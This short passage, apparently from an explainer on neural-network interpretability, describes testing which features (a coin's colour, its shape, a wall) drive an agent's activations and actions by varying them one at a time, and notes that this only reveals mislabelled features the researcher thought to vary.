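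To find out which category the network uses, a researcher can vary the coin's color, its shape and the wall one at a time, and record which changes affect the activations and the action. This can show that a label is wrong, but only if the error involves a feature the researcher thought to vary.
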